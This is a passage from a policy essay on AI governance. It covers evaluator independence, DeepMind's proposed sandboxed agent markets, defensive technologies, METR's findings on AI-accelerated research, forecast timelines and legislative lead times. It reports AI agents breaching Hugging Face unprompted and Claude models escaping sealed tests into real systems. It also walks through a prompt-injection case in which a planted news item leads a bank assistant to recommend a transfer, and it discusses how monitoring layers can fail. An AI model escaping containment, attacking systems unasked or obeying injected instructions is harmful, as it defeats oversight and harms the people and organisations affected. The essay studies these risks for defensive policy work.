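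Neither arrangement guarantees independence. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR has its own funding, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to a list of posts by METR, but it still needs a company's permission to work inside it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators "know that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood similarly admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face inquiry.

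The companies also have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Putting more evaluators in more companies would give attackers more people and machines to target.

A law could specify who chooses the evaluators and what happens when they find a problem. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

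### Why danger may come from many agents together

Evaluators usually examine one company's models. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this could miss the most important system. Most safety research assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear as a single model built by one developer. Tomašev and colleagues think it might instead arise from a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own.

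Their reasoning is partly economic. Using the most capable model for every task is expensive, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists for most tasks. These specialists will have different skills, tools and data. Shared communication standards already let agents find one another and exchange work. Once agents are cheap to connect, a group of them, like a company, may be able to do things that no member could do alone. A better program for dividing up the work could then suddenly raise the group's abilities without anyone training a new model.

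An evaluator could easily miss abilities that emerge only when AI agents work together, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no single member could solve, and for clusters of agents that communicate intensively and persist over time.

Single models have become much more capable since the paper came out in December 2025, which weakens the part of its argument that depends on gaps in their abilities, but not the part about cost. The Hugging Face breach supports the concern about groups of agents, since many agents took part and Greenblatt said afterwards that researchers lack good ways to understand what agents are doing when they work together. It isn't an example of a patchwork, though, because the agents all belonged to one company rather than trading independently in a market.

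### One transaction, step by step

Tomašev and colleagues want such agents to trade inside a "sandbox", a controlled market separate from the open internet and real financial systems. They propose four layers of protection: the rules of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and outside regulation.

The paper describes four agents that produce a financial report together. Agent A manages the job, B searches for news and company filings, C extracts the figures, and D analyses them by running code. Under the proposed rules, the job would go roughly like this:

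1. Before any of them may trade, each agent passes safety tests and registers a role, such as "data analyst". It receives an identity that nobody can forge, linked to the legal identity of its owner. Authorised overseers must be able to stop it at any time.
2. A checks the reputations of the available agents and hires B. B can reach outside data only through approved gateways, and software screens whatever B retrieves for hidden instructions that an attacker may have planted.
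3. C reads the filings and passes on the revenue and profit figures. Its role gives it access to those documents but not to the tools for running code.
4. If the analysis counts as a high-stakes task, D has to deposit a bond before accepting it. D can't query the database directly and must send its requests through a monitored gateway.
5. A smart contract, which is a program that releases payment when certain conditions hold, checks that D stayed within its limits on data and computing power. An AI judge supplied by an independent body decides whether the work is good enough. If the check fails, D goes unpaid and overseers investigate.
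6. A assembles the report, and a person approves it before it leaves the sandbox. A tamper-proof ledger keeps a record of every step, so investigators can trace a harmful result back to the decision that caused it.

Circuit breakers would operate throughout. If D suddenly began creating new agents or making far more transactions than usual, the market could raise D's fees, slow it down or quarantine it. In an emergency, the market could suspend all non-essential activity until someone had found the problem.

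The bond works only if cheating is likely to come to light. Suppose D's owner could gain an amount *G* by cheating, loses the bond *D* if caught, and has a probability *q* of being caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*G*.

A bond slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough to deter it when the market catches half of all cheats. If the market catches only one in ten, the bond has to exceed nine times the gain, which honest owners may not be able to afford. A bond also deters only owners who care about money.

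Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But suppose one attack in a hundred exploited a weakness that all the layers shared, perhaps because the agents and the AI judge were built on the same model. About one attack in a hundred would then succeed, roughly a hundred times as many as if the failures were unrelated. Tomašev and colleagues themselves say that the layers' failures have to be largely uncorrelated.

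### What exists of this design

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a design and calls for prototypes of several kinds of market, starting with narrow uses that people can easily control. No one has published a test of the complete design, but some of its components are already used elsewhere. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, and software engineers have long restricted what each program can access.

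Tools for overseeing agents are hard to combine. Kumar and Jha (2026) surveyed them in *The Missing Layer* and found that each team tends to build its own rules, logs and monitors, which don't work with anyone else's. In their invented example, which could easily happen to Agent B, an attacker publishes a news item containing a hidden instruction to recommend a money transfer. A bank's AI assistant reads the item and drafts an email to a client recommending the transfer. The assistant has permission only to draft emails, and the logs record everything it does, but a busy manager approves the draft and the money is transferred before anyone notices.

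The example is a problem for the sandbox, which relies on human approval as one of its last defences. A tired person might approve the hundredth report of the day without checking it carefully, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers. Kumar and Jha think the bank needed a rule that software could enforce, under which material from news sites may inform a summary but may not produce a recommendation to act. They are developing a prototype, CARMA, that turns written rules into automatic limits for agents that move data between databases. The prototype is useful evidence that one component can work, but it covers only database work, not a market of competing agents.

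Two practical problems may be harder than the engineering. The first is that agents earn money by affecting the outside world, so every connection that makes the sandbox useful is also a way out of it. Even simple isolation can fail. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's Claude models escaped from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and got into other organisations' real systems. The second problem is that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so owners may prefer markets without them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, but that depends on customers being willing to pay for safety.

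### Buterin's defensive technologies

In d/acc, Buterin assumes that some attacks will get through and aims to limit the damage. He groups defensive technologies by whether they protect the physical or the digital world. Physical defence includes protection against disease and large-scale defence, such as solar panels and satellite internet that keep working when an attacker cuts the main networks. He divides digital defence into cyber defence and information defence, based on whether reasonable people who know the facts can agree on who the attacker was. They can in cyber defence, but may not in information defence because they may disagree about what is propaganda and what is opinion. For information defence, he prefers tools such as Community Notes on the social network X, which displays a correction only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

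He favours defences that work without anyone deciding who is dangerous. Far-ultraviolet light is a good example from biology. Lamps in the ceiling emit light at a wavelength that kills germs in the air but hardly penetrates human skin. In 2022, British and American researchers released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber whose ventilation changed the air about three times an hour. The lamps removed as many live bacteria as another 184 air changes would have. With a constant source, the level of bacteria falls in proportion to the rate of removal, so the remaining share was

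3 / (3 + 184) ≈ 1.6%.

The light works without anyone first identifying the germ, so it should also work on many new ones. It does nothing about infections that spread by touch or food, and it produces some ozone, which ventilation has to remove. Above all, somebody has to pay for the lamps and install them before an outbreak.

The US military research agency DARPA ran a contest to find out whether AI could repair software without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the code. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use. A small charity could therefore benefit from the same defence as a large bank, which is what Buterin means by decentralised.

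### Whether defence is keeping up

Attackers have the same technology. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. The following year, one reason Amodei gave for compulsory testing was that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had disrupted cybersecurity. The breaches of July 2026 were worse in one respect, because OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face.

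These cases don't reliably show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. DARPA's contest measured defence under favourable conditions, with well-funded teams and prepared software. Reports of attacks are biased the other way, because successful break-ins make the news while thousands of failed attempts go unnoticed. The cases do show that finding flaws and writing repairs have become much cheaper. Installing repairs has not sped up as much, because organisations such as hospitals may have to keep using old machines that nobody dares to update. Each day of delay helps attackers who can turn a newly published repair into an attack within hours.

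In biology, defenders have at least shown that they can react. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software often failed to recognise them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. However, the researchers had warned the makers before publishing, and an attacker would give no warning.

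Liability could reduce the delay in installing repairs. In a January 2025 essay, Buterin proposes making the owners of equipment pay if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give companies with neglected servers a reason to secure them. He also wants users to be liable, because they decide what an AI does. This would encourage developers to build tools that stay under a person's control. Because many users could not pay for a major disaster, he accepts liability for the companies that develop models or offer them to the public too. But no company could pay for a pandemic either, and if no one survived a catastrophe, no one could claim damages.

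### When attackers have the advantage

A defender often has to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. If a network has 100 weak points and each is 99 per cent secure, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Adding defenders helps if they make each point more secure. At 99.99 per cent each, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two researchers on AI governance, argued in 2019 that when both sides begin searching for software flaws, attackers may benefit first, but defenders may eventually find and repair nearly all of them if the search continues.

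This reasoning fails where no good repair exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life. Human, animal and plant immune systems might not recognise them, and the scientists doubted that existing countermeasures would be enough. Nobody can build such bacteria yet, and the scientists recommended against trying. A million people working on defence would help little if they had no effective treatment, or if the bacteria spread faster than they could deliver one.

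For threats of this kind, preventing anyone from making the weapon is far more promising than defending against it. Prevention requires the kind of control over dangerous technology that d/acc tries to do without. Buterin partly accepts this, since he proposes weekly signatures for AI chips as a fallback in case defensive technology isn't ready in time.

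## How much time is left to change course

These measures have no single deadline, because different events would make different measures useless. Estimating the deadline for chip licensing, for example, requires identifying the event after which licensing would no longer help, finding a forecast of that event or something close to it, and checking the forecaster's assumptions. There are three main candidates for such events: people stop directing AI research, dangerous abilities spread in open-weight models, or the economy comes to depend on AI so heavily that no government will accept the cost of a halt.

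### AI research without human direction

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. AI already helps with this research, so the deadline is the point at which the people in charge can no longer follow the process or stop it. Measures that rely on people having time to read and react would fail first. Annual audits would assess models that were already several generations old, and regulators would have to lower their limits on computing power repeatedly. Hardware that can switch chips off might work for longer, if factories had already installed it and no AI system had found a way around it.

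The best evidence of how close this point is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, from August to October, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their main measure, a combined benchmark score, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

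METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Its guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Applied to the benchmark figure, that makes the speed-up due to AI

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

This number depends heavily on which models METR counts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The same calculation then gives an AI speed-up of only 1.3. The benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

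Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising a report with the company's own analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with private data and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

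The company's other figures are more dramatic and less reliable. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

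None of this shows that the acceleration sustains itself. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes a fraction *k* of the time the previous one took, and the first takes a time *a*. If *k* is below 1, the gaps keep shrinking, and the whole endless series of doublings would fit into

*a* / (1 − *k*).

If the first doubling takes six months and *k* is 0.8, that is 30 months. Chips or electricity would run short before then, but progress could already be too fast for anyone to supervise by that point. If *k* is above 1, because the remaining problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades. METR measured a change in speed over one year, which is not enough to determine *k*.

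METR's findings suggest that AI research at Anthropic still needs people. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. According to McCandlish's account of METR's report, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in that finding.

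In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it thought the catastrophic risk from them was low. A company can therefore cross its own warning threshold months before anyone outside knows.

### What task length can and can't show

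Many forecasts have relied on a simpler measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR once estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tests in January 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer increase that share so quickly.

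Forecasts depend as much on the success rate required as on the trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, almost eleven times its 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If both grow at the same rate, the 80 per cent figure will take two years to reach today's 50 per cent figure at the older pace, and about one year at the faster one. Two people who agree on the trend can therefore disagree by a year or more about when AI will handle tasks of a given length, because one of them requires a higher success rate.

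METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already scored at least that. Even a perfect measurement might not give a date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) pointed out that nobody knows what horizon would let an AI replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would.

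### The shortest forecasts

These three forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, which became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By January 2026 the group had moved fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The group has since shortened its timelines. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

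The newest forecast, of 10 November, concerns a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". AI reaches it when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave the superhuman researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

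METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. The group used several methods:

| Method | Expected date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
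| Keep only the runs of the group's computer model that match a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The results agree well, but the methods are not independent, because most of them rest on recent figures from Anthropic. If the company's progress has been unusual or its benchmarks misleading, those methods will share the same error. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. They take that as evidence that the model was too slow, but it might also mean that the measured speed-up is too high. They published quickly and invited corrections, though they doubted that any mistake would change their main conclusions. They also want a pause, but they have previously moved their forecast to later dates, which is evidence that they don't always choose the most alarming answer.

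Others inside the industry expect something similar. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that the company might fail completely to meet that goal. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper in which more than 20 researchers wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would be able to automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, warned of a sharp rise in danger as soon as 2027 or 2028, according to Common Dreams.

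Anyone planning safety measures should treat the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as a likely deadline for those that depend on people understanding the research, because what follows might take only months. Its arrival would not by itself end human control, since a company that had one could still decide to turn it off.

### Models nobody can recall

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it in private. Measures that depend on controlling access to a dangerous ability therefore stop working at about the time open-weight models gain that ability. Each dangerous ability has its own deadline, which depends on when it first appears in a company's closed model and how long open-weight models take to match it.

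Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier it had found gaps of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. These are averages over general tests, and the lag for a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, could be quite different. Both estimates predate the events of 2026.

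The gap between leading companies' models and open-weight models may be wider than published models suggest. By October, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models in four months. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months and open-weight developers catch up three months after its release, everyone else has six months to prepare, but only if someone tells them what is coming. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could give that warning.

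Faster research inside the leading companies would widen the gap further, unless their rivals sped up too. A company that makes two years of progress while an open-weight developer makes one gains another year's lead, measured at the slower developer's pace. So the first two deadlines can move in opposite directions, with self-improvement arriving sooner while open-weight models fall further behind. Theft could undo that lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

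After an open-weight release, the original developer can no longer monitor what users do with the model. Later findings by embedded evaluators also become much less useful, since the company can't correct copies it doesn't control. A release weakens controls on training larger models much less, because a downloaded model doesn't come with the chips needed to train its successor. Defences against disease and hacking still work after a release and become more important, but they may have to be ready even sooner. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His warning concerned more capable versions of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and those agents didn't need anyone to publish their parameters.

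### Money and dependence

The economic deadline cannot be tested for in a laboratory. It would pass when a halt became so expensive that no government would order one, whatever the danger.

Revenue growth shows how quickly the financial cost of slowing AI development may be rising. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing eightfold a year. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models and more revenue. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation in history, after which many more savers and funds would lose money if development slowed.

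Concern about the economy may already influence AI policy. An opinion article in Common Dreams says Trump resists guardrails because he believes AI is holding up the stock market and fears a slowdown would damage the economy. The article cites no evidence for his motives, so it is better evidence of how campaigners explain his resistance than of what caused it.

Investors and users depend on AI in different ways. Investors have paid for growth that future models are supposed to deliver, so a pause in training would hurt them at once. A hospital or bank that relies on an existing model would lose nothing immediately, because the model would keep running. Buterin's soft pause would hurt both groups, because it would also cut the computing power available for ordinary services. Users' dependence therefore limits the time left mainly for his scheme, while investors' dependence threatens any pause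 in training. Neither would do much to prevent outside testing or chip location checks, which cost far less.

This deadline is also the easiest of the three to reverse. In 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19, so a high cost does not rule out a halt. But governments will want stronger evidence of danger before accepting that cost. A crash in AI shares could suddenly make a halt cheaper, although a government in a financial crisis might be even less willing to restrict a major industry.

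### Why the forecasts cannot be averaged

Forecasters who study AI more broadly give much later dates than the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute published its latest survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in June 2026. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Their median date for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, had dates in between in July 2026:

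| Source | Event | Date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | A company target |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system passes a fixed set of tests |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | The tests include robotics |
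| Superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Experts | AGI | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The 2027 and 2050 dates are forecasts of different events, so they don't contradict each other. Their average, about 2038, isn't a forecast of either event. An AI could run Anthropic's research in 2027 and still be worse than most good lawyers or head teachers at their jobs for years, although the AI Futures Project thinks such a gap would be short. The later Metaculus question requires a system that can assemble a model car, which has little to do with whether AI can improve its own code.

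The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), so an unconditional median would be later. The AI Futures Project's date assumes no deliberate slowdown and would be later if one became likely, so it can't show on its own whether pacing can succeed.

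Recent track records favour the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

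That is a good reason to give the superforecasters' later dates less weight, but not to ignore them. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress is a short test, and it provides little evidence about obstacles that might appear only near the end. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, argued in early 2026 that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to come true, and that real-world inertia would delay any complete change in society. His argument applies better to an economy run by AI than to research inside a single company, where the machines, the data and most of the necessary permissions are already in one place.

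### Three planning cases

A plan still needs numbers, and three cases cover most of the range of forecasts. Their median deadlines are two, five and twenty years from late 2026, which fall in late 2028, late 2031 and late 2046. The cases are illustrations, not new forecasts, and a reader can apply a different one to each measure. The two-year median is close to OpenAI's target, the five-year median to the later Metaculus date, and the twenty-year median to the superforecasters' median. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher is earlier than all three medians.

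A median of two years does not mean that two years are guaranteed. It means that the deadline is as likely to come sooner as later. If the risk of passing the deadline is the same every year, and the median is *m* years, then the chance that it is still ahead after *t* years is

2^(−*t*/*m*).

| Median deadline | Still ahead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 50% | 18% |
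| 5 years | 87% | 76% | 50% |
| 20 years | 97% | 93% | 84% |

Even with the shortest median, a measure that takes five years has nearly a one-in-five chance of arriving in time. With a median of five years, a measure that takes one year has a 13 per cent chance of arriving too late. These figures rest on the crude assumption that risk is constant. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's reasoning would concentrate most of the risk in 2027 and 2028, which gives slow measures a lower chance of arriving in time. If progress then ran into a bottleneck in those years, they should move the remaining risk much later.

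## How long laws, treaties and safeguards take

A deadline five years away leaves plenty of time for some safety measures but too little for others. Existing laws and treaties give some idea of how long the political work can take. Measures that need new hardware must also wait for companies to replace their chips.

### From proposal to first legal duty

Eight adopted measures took between six months and thirteen years:

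| Measure | Start | Signed or opened for signature | First binding duty | Years from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 26 April 1986 (Chernobyl accident) | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 0.5 |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1.0 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1.8 |
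| Illinois's SB 315 | 24 January 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 (audits 2028) | 1.9 (audits 2.9) |
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 22 March 1985 (mandate to negotiate) | 16 September 1987 | 1 July 1989 | 4.3 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 4 December 1961 (UN resolution) | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 8.2 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 18 April 1984 (full US draft) | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 13.0 |

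The starting dates involve some judgement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took eight years from the UN resolution calling for it, but only four and a half from the first American draft in August 1965. The list also makes the prospects for new proposals look better than they are, because it contains only measures that succeeded. Many bills and draft treaties never become binding.

American states moved quickly, though California needed two attempts over about 19 months to pass a law on catastrophic AI risks. Legislators introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then convened a group of experts to work out a policy. Legislators proposed SB 53 in January 2025 and enacted it that September, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*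 (2025), an archived copy of the law. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The leading companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily by then, so they had little new work to do.

In New York, the longest wait came after the legislature voted. Both houses passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it didn't reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December, and she insisted on changes that weakened it considerably, as Berman and Oberfield noted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). The act was originally due to take effect on 19 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. On 27 March, Hochul signed amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, more than nine months after the original date. Davis Wright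 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law, although New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

New York's officials used part of the delay to set up oversight. By late November 2026 they had opened a portal where large developers must register, and the attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently, with $55 million in donations and capital. The governor's office first announced the centre in January.

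In Illinois, it will take a year longer to start checking AI companies than to make them disclose some information. The state Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026, and the governor signed it less than seven weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. A legislator had filed the bill sixteen months before the Senate vote, but Illinois bills often start as placeholders, so that interval may not reflect how long the work took. Some disclosure duties and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027. The duty to hire an independent auditor begins in January 2028, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says gives developers time to build their compliance programmes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for large developers' safety frameworks.

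Auditors need time to prepare too. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits only from 2030, to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois's timetable of eighteen months from signature to audit is ambitious compared with that draft.

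Europe's AI Act took longer and covers far more. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its first prohibitions applied in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. The 2021 proposal contained no rules for such models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, which was much faster than starting a new law. Having a bill already under way can therefore shorten the lead time for dealing with an unforeseen danger.

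The act's lead time also grew after adoption. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as machinery a year later. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first group of rules will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

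### What made some treaties fast

Governments can move quickly after a disaster. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges a state to tell others promptly about an accident whose radiation could harm them. It was finished within five months of Chernobyl and entered into force a month later. Diplomats could draw on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985, and Article 12 let the convention take effect thirty days after three states had agreed to be bound. Governments could also comply without changing how they ran their reactors.

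Rules on running reactors took much longer than rules on reporting accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires governments to regulate their nuclear power stations, entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the Chernobyl accident. This suggests that if an AI disaster made regulation possible, governments would agree quickly on reporting accidents and more slowly on preventing them, unless somebody had already drafted the rules on prevention.

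The Montreal Protocol was an intermediate case. In March 1985, governments agreed on a general treaty on the ozone layer and called for negotiations on the chemicals that damage it. The resulting protocol first froze consumption of the main chemicals at 1986 levels. It also let members tighten the limits by a vote, without ratifying a new treaty each time. In June 1990 they used this power to replace a planned 50% cut with a complete phase-out, which became binding in March 1991. This change took about nine months, compared with more than four years to create the original rule.

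The chemical weapons negotiators faced a harder problem, because they wanted inspectors to enter factories and military sites. The convention could not take effect until 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification. A preparatory commission spent the four years between the convention's opening for signature and its entry into force hiring and training inspectors and writing their procedures, so inspections could begin in June 1997, about a month after the convention took effect. If the commission had waited for the last required ratification, the convention would have taken effect with nobody to enforce it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left more of this work until after it took effect. Article III gave its original members up to two years from that date to conclude inspection agreements, and many missed the deadline.

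### How fast new chips could replace old ones

Some safeguards, such as Nvidia's location software, can work on chips already in use. Buterin's weekly signatures and the sealed chips that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe need new hardware, so how long they take depends on how quickly new chips come to provide most of the world's AI computing power.

That supply grows by some factor *G* each year, and a fraction *s* of the old chips' computing power survives each year as owners retire the rest. After *t* years, the old chips' share of the total is

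(*s*/*G*)^*t*.

The research group Epoch AI has published two useful estimates of *G*. In early 2025 it put the growth in the computing power of installed Nvidia chips at about 2.3-fold a year, and in early 2026 it put the growth for all major chip designers at about 3.3-fold. Nobody knows how quickly owners will retire their chips. If they retire 15 per cent of the old computing power a year, so that *s* is 0.85, the wait looks like this:

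| Yearly growth in total computing power | New chips reach 90% of the total | New chips reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.1 years | 8.1 years |
| 2.3-fold | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.3-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

Fast industry growth speeds up the replacement of older chips. People who want both the safeguard and a slower industry therefore face a tradeoff, because the safeguard would spread more slowly if companies bought fewer chips.

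These times assume that every new chip contains the safeguard. If Chinese manufacturers left it out and supplied a tenth of the new computing power, the protected share could never exceed 90 per cent. Getting the large manufacturers to include the safeguard may then matter more than replacing old chips faster.

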